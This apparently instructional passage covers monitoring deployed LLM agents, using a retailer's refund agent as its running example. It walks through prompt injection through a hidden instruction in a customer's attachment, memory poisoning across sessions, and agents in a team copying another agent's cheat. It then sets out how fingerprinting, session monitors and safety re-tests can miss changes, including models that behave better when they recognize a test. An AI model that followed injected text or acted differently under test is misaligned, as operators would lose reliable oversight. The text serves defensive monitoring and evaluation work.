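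All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the rates don't apply directly to refunds. But the experiments do show that testing an agent alone can miss how it behaves in a team. If the retailer's 300 copies share a case log, the retailer should add a forbidden refund marked "approved" to the log and rerun the certification tests. It should also move violations from the shared log to a separate file for investigators, because labeling them as rejected may not be enough.

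### Prompt injection as session takeover

In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that an agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool's response. The model receives this text in the same prompt as its legitimate instructions and may follow the attacker's instructions too. Suppose a customer of the retailer attaches a courier's letter with a hidden instruction to issue $200 in store credit. If the agent complies, it uses its own credentials and an approved tool, and every entry in the configuration record still matches.

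A hijacked agent still has valid credentials, so checking them doesn't reveal the takeover, but restricting what they permit can limit the damage. According to Otsuka and colleagues, an agent that passes work to another should hand over narrower permissions than its own, so that a hijacked agent can't gain new powers by delegating.

A monitor that recognizes users by their habits is less likely to detect a hijacked agent than a stranger at a keyboard. The stranger types differently from the usual user, but the hijacked agent's text still comes from the same model, so its style may not change at all. The operator's refund policy also stays in the prompt alongside the attacker's hidden instruction, and the agent may follow the policy for most of the conversation and break it once.

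An operator's own change can make a running system easier to take over. In July 2025, a change to Grok restored instructions to reflect the tone and context of the posts it answered, and xAI found that these instructions led it to repeat other users' extremist views. Re-tests after a prompt change should therefore include hostile documents and messages, even if the change concerns only style.

### What a session monitor compares

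A session monitor compares the agent's current activity with its certified configuration, its past behavior and the task it has been given. For the retailer's agent, useful signals include:

| Signal | Baseline | What a mismatch may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt sent to the model | Certified template and the rules for filling it | A silent edit or a missing policy |
| Tool calls, including order, amount and recipient | Usual calls for this kind of request | Takeover, or an unusual but honest case |
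| Text the agent read just before acting | Instructions from the operator and customer | An action that originated in a document |
| Share of refunds granted and refused | Rates at certification | Drift, or a change in what customers ask for |
| Length, layout and hedging of replies | Replies at a similar point in earlier sessions | Drift in manner, or a changed model |
| New memory notes and messages from other agents | Their recorded sources | Planted notes or copied violations |

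Simple software can calculate some of these signals. Ding and colleagues separated drifted answers from ordinary ones using six features of the text, including length, paragraph breaks and frequency of hedging, without using another model to judge the answers. These features wouldn't reliably reveal a takeover, and tool calls are a better signal for that.

The monitor must also identify which agent acted. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that 45.6 percent of organizations run agents on shared keys. If the retailer's refund agent and its marketing agent share a key, the tool's log combines their calls, and neither agent has a clear baseline.

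### Short and long time windows

A takeover can cause harm in one conversation, whereas slow drift may be visible only across thousands. Suppose the agent handles 5,000 conversations a day and normally issues store credit in 2 percent of them, or 100 a day. If the conversations are independent, the daily number has a standard deviation of about 10. A hijacked conversation that issues five credits would raise a typical day's total from 100 to 105, which is within normal variation. A monitor that checks each conversation separately would notice the repeated credits immediately and could block the second.

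Now suppose that the share of conversations with a credit rises by 0.1 percentage points a week. After three weeks it is 2.3 percent, or 115 credits a day. No single conversation looks strange, and one day's total is only 1.5 standard deviations above normal. But over a week at that rate, the agent issues about 805 credits instead of 700, with a standard deviation of about 26. That is four standard deviations above normal, so chance is unlikely to explain it, although a week of late deliveries could.

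The short-window check runs so often that it needs a strict definition of suspicious behavior. If it wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000, it interrupts about five honest customers a day. The long-window check runs far less often and can detect smaller differences, but by the time it detects one, the agent has already issued the extra credits.

Some attacks can escape both windows. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts attacks by whether they unfold within one model call, within one session, across sessions or through triggers that lie dormant in the weights. In an attack across sessions, a document can plant a false note in an agent's memory that changes its behavior weeks later in an unrelated session, and both sessions can look normal. None of the benchmarks in the survey, which covers 116 papers, tests for this kind of attack.

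The retailer can record which conversation and document each note came from. If it later finds that a courier's letter contained hidden instructions, it can delete every note that came from that letter and review the refunds that relied on those notes.

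## Choosing a behavioral fingerprint that reveals change

A session monitor measures real conversations, so its signals also change when customers ask for different things. The retailer can avoid this by regularly sending the same probes to the endpoint and comparing the answers with a baseline. The probes and the distribution of answers to them form a behavioral fingerprint. Because the inputs stay fixed, a shift in the answers larger than replication variance points to a change in the system.

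To identify the model behind an endpoint, the retailer needs probes whose answers stay the same when someone edits a system prompt or patches the serving software. If it wants to know whether anything has changed since January, it needs probes whose answers change after those edits and patches.

### Identifying the model

Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. In one test, a model called OpenChat answered that it was ChatGPT (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024). *LLMmap* instead uses questions whose answers differ as much as possible between models, but as little as possible when one model's system prompt or sampling settings change. A question about the date of a model's training data works well even when the model invents the answer, because different versions tend to invent different answers. With eight questions, the tool identified 42 model versions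 with over 95 percent accuracy.

Tracing a modified model to its parent is harder. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) ran LLMmap on 22 suspect models. LLMmap ranked the right parent first for only five of them and in the top three for 11.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, audit relays, which resell access to other companies' models. Their five probes ask the model to choose from a short list, such as a set of numbers or colors, because models have different favorites. The auditor sends each probe 50 times and compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted endpoint. A chi-squared test gives each probe a p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed. The method then combines the five p-values:

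T = (1/5) Σ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)]

p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

Suppose four probes give p-values of 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.001. The first four add nothing to the sum and the fifth adds about 318, so T is about 64 and the combined p-value is 0.005. A plain average of the five p-values would be 0.4, which would hide the difference found by the fifth probe.

Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For the four claimed models they examined most closely, an audit of 250 requests was correct more than 99.5 percent of the time and cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents. With stored answers from other models, the method can also identify the most likely substitute. But the method sometimes rejected the correct model when its configuration had changed.

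### One method's false alarm is another's detection

Some endpoints return only a tool call, with no text to compare. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) fingerprints a model by which tool it picks when several would do the same job, such as three calendar tools with different names. With 1,000 requests per model, for less than $1, the method told apart all 630 pairs of models tested.

They then added three harmless system prompts, one at a time, to five models without changing the models' weights. The tool-choice test wrongly reported a different model in one of the 15 cases. Model Equality Testing, which compares whole answers, did so in ten, and a test based on token ranks did so in eight. For three of the five models, a system message containing a single space changed the result of Model Equality Testing.

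These reports are errors if the aim is to identify the model, but they would be correct for the retailer, because a provider that adds a system prompt has changed the certified configuration. The retailer should therefore check what the researchers counted as a false alarm before choosing a method for its low false-alarm rate.

Wang and colleagues also describe a way to detect hidden prompts. Providers report how many input tokens they processed, so a total higher than the customer's count suggests that the provider added text. They scanned 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and 44 percent departed from the model's official prompt format. The count would not reveal that someone had rewritten a hidden prompt without changing its length.

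Provider labels are a poor substitute for probes. OpenAI's responses can include a "system fingerprint", a code that its documentation says identifies the configuration behind the response. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent 11,600 identical requests to each of six OpenAI model names over two months. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, including names with a fixed release date, and no code accounted for more than 18.8 percent of a name's responses. A retailer that re-tested its agent at every new code could have to do so dozens of times in two months, even though many of the differences may have no effect on behavior.

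### Model Equality Testing: comparing whole answers

The test in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) needs only the text of the model's answers. The study used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a fragment of a Wikipedia article. The tester collects about ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long, as a baseline, and collects the same number at the later check. The baseline can come from published weights or from the same endpoint at an earlier date.

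The test scores the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where they have the same token. It then calculates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = average similarity within the baseline + average similarity within the new answers − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

Suppose two baseline answers match at 12 positions on average, two new answers also match at 12, and a baseline answer matches a new one at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If nothing had changed, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

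A permutation test shows whether a distance of 6 is more than chance would produce. The tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups that differ only by chance, and recalculates the distance. The tester repeats the split and recalculation 1,000 times. If 20 of those splits give a distance of 6 or more, the p-value is 0.02.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models that they had quantized or watermarked (altered so that their text carries a hidden statistical mark). At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4 percent of the time, but it was much worse at detecting a reduction in numerical precision from 32 to 16 bits. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even though the probes were unrelated to code.

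Cai and colleagues had much less success with quantized versions of smaller models. The test detected them less than 20 percent of the time and usually about 5 percent, which is no better than chance for a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Both groups used answers of up to 50 tokens at temperature 1, so those settings don't explain the disagreement. A tester worried about quantization should first try the method on a model they can quantize themselves.

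If the weights are public, the tester can learn more from each answer. In the rank-based test that Karvonen and colleagues describe, the tester runs a trusted copy of the model and draws about 100 answers to each prompt. The tester then ranks the endpoint's answer among them by the probabilities the trusted copy assigns. If the endpoint serves the same model, every rank should be equally common.

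### Log-probability tracking: reading the odds behind a token

An answer shows which token the model picked but not how close the alternatives were. Some endpoints also return log probabilities, usually for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to detect small changes with very short requests.

The tester sends the single letter "x" ten times and asks for one token of output each time. The software averages each candidate's log probability over the ten responses. If a candidate is missing from a response, the software gives it the lowest value in that response. At the later check the tester repeats the process, and the software calculates the average difference over all n candidates:

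S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here āᵢ is candidate i's average log probability in the baseline and b̄ᵢ is its average now. Suppose the model originally gave two candidates probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, and now gives them 55 and 45 percent. Their log probabilities move from −0.51 and −0.92 to −0.60 and −0.80, so S is about 0.10. Ten sampled tokens would rarely reveal such a small shift. Log probabilities also fluctuate between identical requests, so a permutation test checks whether 0.10 is unusual.

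In experiments, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, was harder to detect. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a full fine-tuning step.

The main obstacle is access, because only 23 percent of the OpenRouter endpoints that responded returned log probabilities, and providers can change their rules at any time. Within one hour in September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter, which made one-token checks impossible there.

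### B3IT: inputs on the border between two tokens

B3IT, a later method by Chauvin and colleagues, needs only the first token of the answer. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more next tokens are tied or nearly tied for most likely.

Suppose only two tokens, a and b, are plausible, and the model's score for a exceeds its score for b by d. At temperature T, the chance of picking a is:

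P(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

The table shows what happens when a tiny change to the model raises d by 0.01.

| Temperature | Tied tokens, before (d = 0) | Tied tokens, after (d = 0.01) | Clear favorite, before (d = 2) | Clear favorite, after (d = 2.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.25% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% | 100% | 100% |

At temperature 1, detecting the change would take a huge number of requests with either prompt. At temperature 0.001, the tied prompt goes from an even split to almost always producing "a", while the other prompt always gives the same answer before and after the change.

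Chauvin and colleagues prove the general result using a signal-to-noise ratio, which determines how well the best possible test can detect a small change. For two tokens it reduces to:

SNR² = g² × P(a) × P(b) / T²

Here g measures how strongly the change affects the gap d. When the tokens are tied, P(a) × P(b) is always ¼, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. When a is the clear favorite, P(b) shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−d/T), much faster than T², so the ratio falls to zero and the prompt can't be used to detect the change.

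Exact ties should be extremely rare, but rounding and serving noise, which make outputs hard to reproduce, also help the tester find border inputs. The tester sends many one-token prompts to the endpoint three times each at temperature 0 and keeps any prompt that gets more than one distinct answer. When two answers are equally likely, all three tries match a quarter of the time, so the tester finds three-quarters of these even ties. The tester then records 50 answers to each border input as the baseline.

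### A worked test with two tied tokens

The simplest B3IT test reports a change if any token appears in only the baseline answers or only the new ones. Suppose a border input has two equally likely tokens, and the tester compares 50 baseline answers with three new ones.

If a change breaks the tie, the model now always picks the same token, say a. The test misses this only if all 50 baseline answers were also a:

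(½)⁵⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,000,000,000,000,000

If nothing has changed, the test gives a false alarm whenever the three new answers are all a or all b:

2 × (½)³ = 25%

The same calculation for the baseline gives 2 × (½)⁵⁰, which is too small to matter. A retailer that ran this test every hour would get about six false alarms a day. The miss rate is also tiny only if the change breaks the tie completely. If the change shifts the odds to just 90–10, three new answers will still include both tokens 27 percent of the time, and the test will miss the change.

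The experiments therefore use five border inputs and average a graded score, the total variation distance. For two tokens, this is the difference between token a's share of the baseline and its share of the new answers. With an even baseline, three matching answers score 0.5 and a two-to-one split scores 0.17. A change that breaks all five ties gives an average of 0.5. Without a change, the average reaches 0.5 only if all five inputs give three matching answers by chance, and the probability of that is 0.25⁵, or about 1 in 1,000.

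The tester could also reduce false alarms by sending one border input many times, but a change to the model might not break that input's tie. Chauvin and colleagues found that five inputs with ten answers each worked better than one input with 50.

### Stability Monitor: the same prompts for every endpoint

A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for a different model, so after a real change the tester may have to search for new ones. Stability Monitor, described in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026), avoids this by using one fixed set of prompts for every endpoint.

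The monitor sends 800 requests, each only a few tokens long, and uses an embedding model to place answers with similar wording or meaning close together. For each prompt, the monitor calculates the energy distance:

E = 2 × average distance between baseline and new answers − average distance within the baseline − average distance within the new answers

E has the same structure as the maximum mean discrepancy, with the signs reversed because it uses distances instead of similarities. Suppose answers within each group are 0.30 apart on average and answers from different groups are 0.36 apart. Then E is 2 × 0.36 − 0.30 − 0.30 = 0.12. The monitor sums E over all prompts, runs a permutation test and accumulates evidence over repeated checks before it reports a change.

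To validate the monitor, Leshin and colleagues changed a model on their own server while the monitor took a fingerprint every hour. It detected a switch to another model family, a newer version, different serving software and 8-bit quantization, each at the first fingerprint after the change. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The monitor raised no false alarms in these tests, but it took too few fingerprints before each change to estimate how often false alarms occur.

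### Accuracy and cost

Three of the four methods have been tested on TinyChange, a benchmark of slightly altered models. Chauvin and colleagues made these by fine-tuning existing models, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise. Accuracy is the ROC AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher change score to an altered model than to an unaltered one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect method. The costs assume hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices.

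| Method | ROC AUC | Cost per year | Models in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 | 5 |
| Algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 | 5 |
| Model Equality Testing, temperature 1 | 0.670 | $146 | 5 |
| B3IT | 0.9 | $2.2 | 9 |
| Model Equality Testing, temperature 0, same budget as B3IT | 0.61 | $2.2 | 9 |
| Model Equality Testing, temperature 0, larger budget | 0.88 | $67 | 9 |

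The last three rows give the fairest comparison between methods that see only text. B3IT reached 0.9 for $2.2 a year, while the next-best method cost $67 and reached 0.88. B3IT still scored 0.87 on models that differed by a single step of fine-tuning.

The costs in the first three rows are harder to compare with the others. At the quoted prices, $0.14 a year pays for only one log-probability request an hour, so collecting the ten responses for a test takes ten hours. B3IT's $2.2 pays for all 15 requests every hour. Ten log-probability requests an hour would cost about $1.40 a year, so the two methods are closer in price than they appear in the table.

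Log-probability tracking also scores only slightly higher on accuracy than the algebra questions, and their confidence intervals overlap. Its cost advantage is much clearer. Stability Monitor has no comparable score, but it makes 800 requests per fingerprint, while B3IT makes 15.

A detector with an accuracy of 0.9 can still raise more false alarms than real ones, because most hourly checks will have no change to detect and even a small false-alarm rate adds up across them. The benchmark models have at most 9 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest models.

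### Changes found on commercial endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues used B3IT to check 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. Eight endpoints met this condition. The rule filters out brief noise, but it would also have missed the 16-hour Grok fault of July 2025.

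Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of the eight changes. The provider had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A customer who kept using the old name would have been running an uncertified model. Two other changes may reflect a similar redirection of a DeepSeek model, but nobody has confirmed this.

In a longer study, Chauvin and colleagues tracked log-probabilities hourly on 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were on open-weight models and none were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Publishing a model's weights therefore doesn't ensure that its hosts serve them consistently. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter, Nebius, said it makes changes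 regularly.

The log-probability study found 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, while the other study's eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days work out to about 2.4. The studies monitored different endpoints, and the log-probability study used a very strict threshold, counting a change only when a score was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Both rates suggest that an endpoint certified for a year has a substantial chance of changing unannounced in that time.

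The same model can also behave differently across providers. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that served Llama models and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta published. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. One of the researchers, Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test, but the team says no audited provider saw the results before publication.

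Leshin and colleagues compared providers of Kimi-K2, a model from Moonshot, in November 2025. Moonshot's own endpoint was completely stable, while almost every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered a change event. DeepInfra had passed all its tests in the 2024 audit. That audit covered other models and compared them with published weights, so passing it was weak evidence that DeepInfra's endpoint for a different model would stay stable a year later.

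### What these methods miss

Many models reason before they answer, and some providers hide the reasoning. B3IT could not monitor two models on Amazon's Bedrock service because it needs the first token a model produces, which was part of the hidden text. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that 82.8 percent of commercial agent platforms show tool calls but conceal the model's reasoning. A tester can still compare tool calls or finished answers, but may have to pay for hidden reasoning with every probe.

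Serving noise can also trigger an alarm. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but the new hardware may have made no difference that a customer would notice. DeepInfra's Kimi endpoint triggers an alarm at almost every check, so the alarms don't help identify the change that matters. A retailer using such an endpoint needs either a baseline that includes the endpoint's normal fluctuations or a steadier provider.

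Probes can also miss a fault that affects only part of the traffic. The 2025 Claude routing error affected 16 percent of requests at its peak. If a fault on that share of requests always breaks a tie between two answers in favor of the same one, that answer's probability rises only from 50 to 58 percent. The chance that three new answers are all the same rises from 25 to 27 percent, so the simple B3IT test is hardly more likely to raise an alarm.

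Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness when they mixed answers from GPT-5.4 with answers from its smaller version. Their test stopped detecting the smaller model once its share of the answers fell to 60 percent. In simulations, Miao and colleagues estimated the share of traffic going to a substitute more precisely as they sent more requests, provided that the share was the same for every probe.

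A provider could also recognize the probes and answer them from the old model. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that fingerprints can detect unintentional changes but can't prove identity against a provider that tunes its system to pass. Keeping some probes private makes such tuning harder. When Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one's tool choices, the small model passed on the probes it had trained on but failed on new ones.

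An alarm doesn't identify what changed. On one endpoint, log-probability tracking flagged a change in which the tokens differed but their probabilities stayed the same. The researchers think this was a superficial tokenizer change, which probably had little effect on the answers. The size of a shift is also only a rough guide to its importance. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on programming problems, the distance between two endpoints' answers explained about 39 percent of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

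The retailer can at least narrow down where a change happened by sending one set of probes directly to the endpoint and another through the complete agent, with its system prompt, tools and scaffold. If only the answers from the complete agent change, the cause is probably in the retailer's own software. If both sets of answers change, the retailer should ask the provider and check whether the input token count suggests a hidden prompt.

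### Which fingerprint to use

The retailer's main concern is any unannounced change at the endpoint. If the endpoint returns log probabilities, tracking them is the cheapest choice. If it returns only text but shows the first token the model produces, B3IT is the next choice. If the endpoint hides the model's reasoning, the retailer can compare short answers or tool choices, which costs more. The request counts below are for one check with the researchers' settings, after the tester has recorded a baseline.

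| What the tester can see | Purpose | Method | Requests per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | Identify the model among known versions | LLMmap | 8 |
| Text answers, plus trusted endpoints for comparison | Check the claimed model and name a likely substitute | Choice probes of Miao and colleagues | 250 |
| Tool calls, with or without text | Check the claimed model while ignoring most small prompt changes | AgentProv | 500 to 1,000 |
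| Log probabilities | Detect any change | Log-probability tracking | 10, with one token of output each |
| First token at temperature 0 | Detect any change | B3IT | 15, with one token of output each |
| Short text answers | Detect any change, or compare providers using the same prompts | Stability Monitor | 800 |
| Longer text answers | Detect changes in answers to the tester's own prompts | Model Equality Testing | About 250, with up to 50 tokens of output each |

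## Judging whether safety has changed

A fingerprint alarm shows that the agent's answers have shifted, but not whether it now grants more forbidden refunds. Some shifts, like the one after Parasail's hardware switch, may be harmless, while a rise in forbidden refunds from 1 to 2 percent might barely change the agent's answers to the probes. The retailer therefore has to test directly for forbidden refunds, but a full re-test after every alarm would be impractical.

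### A stepped response

Step-up authentication solves a similar problem. A bank may show a customer's balance after a password check but ask for a code from the customer's phone before a large transfer. An operator can handle alarms in the same way, starting with cheap checks and moving to expensive ones if doubt remains. No standard defines the steps, but the retailer might use these:

| Step | What leads to it | What the retailer does | What the agent may do meanwhile |
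|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint alarm | The probes' answers differ from the baseline | Repeats the probes, checks its own logs and asks the provider | Work as usual |
| Short targeted re-test | The alarm repeats | Runs 50 conversations chosen for difficulty | Issue small refunds; staff approve the rest |
| Full re-test | The short test finds new failures, or nobody can explain the change | Repeats the certification tests | Propose refunds, with staff approving each one |
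| Restriction or rollback | The full re-test fails, or the short one fails badly | Removes the refund tool or restores the certified configuration | Answer questions only, until it passes |

A bank customer can enter a code in seconds, but a full re-test may take days, so the retailer has to decide in advance what the agent may do until the test is finished. A mistaken refund costs only a little money, but if an agent could do something irreversible, its operator should restrict it at the first alarm and test afterwards.

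As with the screening test after fine-tuning, a short test with no failures doesn't show that the agent is still safe. If the agent's failure rate on these conversations had risen to 10 percent, 50 conversations would almost certainly include a failure. At 2 percent, there would still be a 36 percent chance of seeing none. Because the retailer picks difficult conversations, it should compare the results with January's results on the same 50, not with the 1 percent limit.

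Rollback works best for the retailer's own changes, such as a new prompt. It may be impossible if the provider has retired the old model. The retailer also has to restore the whole configuration, since an old prompt combined with memory notes from the faulty period is an untested configuration.

### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose the agent fails in a share p of conversations, and the conversations are independent. The chance of n conversations without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate consistent with a clean test, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that would produce a clean test 5 percent of the time:

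p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Fifty clean conversations thus show only that the rate is below about 6 percent, and 300 show that it is below about 1 percent.

The agent's January result was weaker evidence of a low failure rate than it appeared. At the same confidence level, three failures in 400 conversations are consistent with a true rate as high as 1.9 percent. An agent that failed 2 percent of the time would pass the January test about one time in ten. The retailer would have needed about 775 conversations with only three failures to show that the rate was below 1 percent.

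Comparing two versions takes many more conversations, because both results vary by chance. The number needed for each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a rise from 1 to 2 percent:

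n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

| Failure rate rises from 1 percent to | Conversations per version for 80 percent power | Chance of detection with 400 per version |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 280 | 92% |
| 3 percent | 770 | 53% |
| 2 percent | 2,300 | 21% |
| 1.5 percent | 7,700 | 9% |

If the retailer repeats its 400-conversation test after an update, it will probably notice a collapse in safety, but it will miss a doubling of the failure rate about four times in five.

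Testing both versions on the same conversations can reduce the number the retailer needs. If the new version fails wherever the old one did, plus in another 1 percent of conversations, about 800 are enough. If the two versions fail in different conversations, the retailer still needs roughly 2,300.

These numbers also depend on every conversation adding new information. If the retailer's 400 conversations are 100 scripts in four wordings each, and the agent treats all four wordings alike, the sample size is effectively 100. A clean result would then show only that the rate is below about 3 percent.

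### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no change"

Suppose the agent grants six forbidden refunds in 400 conversations after an update, compared with three in January. The difference is not statistically significant, but the retailer cannot conclude from this that the update was harmless. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.7 percentage points to a rise of 2.2, so the data are consistent with both a small improvement and a failure rate several times higher.

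Relying on statistical significance also rewards testers for running small tests. A tester who runs only 20 conversations per version is unlikely to find a significant difference unless the agent has changed a lot.

A non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a new drug isn't much worse than an old one, avoids this problem. Before the test, the tester sets a margin, which is the largest acceptable rise. The new version passes only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the rise is below the margin. A small test produces a wide interval, so the new version usually doesn't pass.

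In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned a small multilingual model on harmless instructions. They compared its answers to harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, using a guard, a model that labels answers as safe or unsafe. In English, the share of answers labeled unsafe rose 0.9 points from 6.9 percent, with an interval for the change from −1.8 to 3.8 points. They report no detected change but warn that "not detected does not mean absent". With a margin of 5 points, the model would pass. With a margin of 2 points, the result would be inconclusive, because the interval includes rises of more than 2 points.

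The retailer can set its margin by working out how many more forbidden refunds a rise in the failure rate would cause. At 5,000 pressured requests a day, a rise of 1 percentage point means 50 more a day. If both versions have a true failure rate of 1 percent, the retailer needs about 1,550 conversations per version for an 80 percent chance of showing that any rise is below 1 point. Cutting the margin to half a point, or 25 refunds a day, raises that number to about 6,200. The new version must also meet the original 1 percent limit, because if the old version was unsafe, a new one that is no worse could be unsafe too.

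### Graders that misread the new answers

A larger sample doesn't help if the grader makes systematic mistakes. Suppose the agent fails in a share p of conversations, and the grader catches a share s of the failures but wrongly flags a share f of the good conversations. The measured failure rate is:

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 0.75 percent, and the grader catches 90 percent of failures and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of good conversations. The measured rate is then 1.2 percent. If an update changes only the agent's writing style, and the grader begins to flag 1.5 percent of good conversations, the measured rate rises to 2.2 percent even though the agent grants no more refunds than before.

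Nikkumbh and colleagues found evidence of this kind of error. The guard flagged 5.2 percent of Korean answers to harmful requests before fine-tuning and 17.9 percent after. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from one training run without knowing which version of the model had written them. All three found a rise, but their estimates were 6.0 to 10.4 percentage points, compared with the guard's 14.1 for the same run. Fine-tuning also raised the share of Korean answers to harmless prompts that the guard flagged by 5.5 points, which suggests that the guard was reacting partly to style.

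Switching to another grader might not have helped. The guard agreed with human labels on 24 of 30 Korean answers, and three alternatives agreed on 18, 20 and 22. Human readers can also disagree. On a second model, the share of Korean answers the guard flagged rose from 19.2 to 40.3 percent after fine-tuning, but only two of four readers found a rise. One of the others marked 83 of 150 answers unsafe before fine-tuning and 84 afterwards, while the guard's count on the same prompts rose from 31 to 66. The guard had missed many of the original model's answers that this reader considered unsafe, so its errors didn't cancel out when the two versions were compared.

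A grader can also mark meaningless replies as unsafe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on tasks such as multiple-choice science questions, whose answers are single letters. Some of the models then answered safety questions with a single letter too, and Llama Guard, a widely used grader, marked many of these replies as unsafe. For one Qwen model trained on the science questions, the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0 to 48.7 percent. A tester who didn't read the replies could mistake this for a severe loss of safety.

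The choice of test can determine whether a model appears more or less safe after further training. After training on school mathematics, one Llama model gave harmful answers much less often than the original model on one set of harmful requests, but more often on another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also measuring the perplexity of the answers, which is how unpredictable the text is to a separate language model. High perplexity suggests that the answers are incoherent, so a person should read them before anyone trusts the safety score.

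Checking tool calls with code avoids much of this problem, but the retailer still needs a grader for what the agent says, such as a promise of a refund it can't make. After an update, people should read a random sample of replies from both versions without knowing which version wrote each one. The sample should include replies the grader passed, because people who read only the flagged replies would never find the failures it missed. If the retailer serves customers in several languages, it needs readers for each, since the check in English would have missed the change in Korean.

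### Scores from a single try

Most tests ask each question once, which can hide inconsistent behavior. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this inconsistency using 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and 18 models each answered every question six times.

The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8 percent on this measure.

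Suppose a model answers a question correctly in five of six tries. Its single-try score is 83 percent. But if a tester picks four of the six answers at random, the chance that all four are correct is only a third:

C(5,4) / C(6,4) = 5/15 = 33%

Here C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b answers from a. The chance that at least one of the four is correct is 100 percent, so the same six answers can make the model look perfect or unreliable, depending on the measure.

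The size of the gap doesn't carry over directly to safety tests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. But repetition matters for the retailer too, because customers can ask again. If each independent attempt has a 2 percent chance of getting a forbidden refund from the agent, a customer who tries ten times has an 18 percent chance of getting at least one.

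An average can also hide a weakness in a few conversations. A 1 percent failure rate could mean that all 400 conversations fail occasionally, or that four of them fail every time. In the second case, anyone who finds the right wording can get a refund every time.

The two January runs suggest that the agent has some weak spots, because one conversation failed in both. If all 400 conversations were equally likely to fail, two runs with three failures each would share a failed conversation only about 2 percent of the time. The retailer should rerun each failed conversation perhaps 20 times. If one fails in most of the reruns, the retailer should fix how the agent handles it, even though the overall failure rate is within the limit.

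### When the model recognizes a test

A test result can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Anthropic studied it in Claude Sonnet 4.5 after running misalignment tests on the model. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, presents this work as an influential case study.

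Suppose the agent recognizes 80 percent of the retailer's scripted conversations as tests and grants no forbidden refunds in them, but grants one in 2 percent of conversations where it believes the customer is real. Its measured failure rate would be 0.4 percent, and it would pass comfortably. Running ten times as many scripted conversations would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 2 percent.

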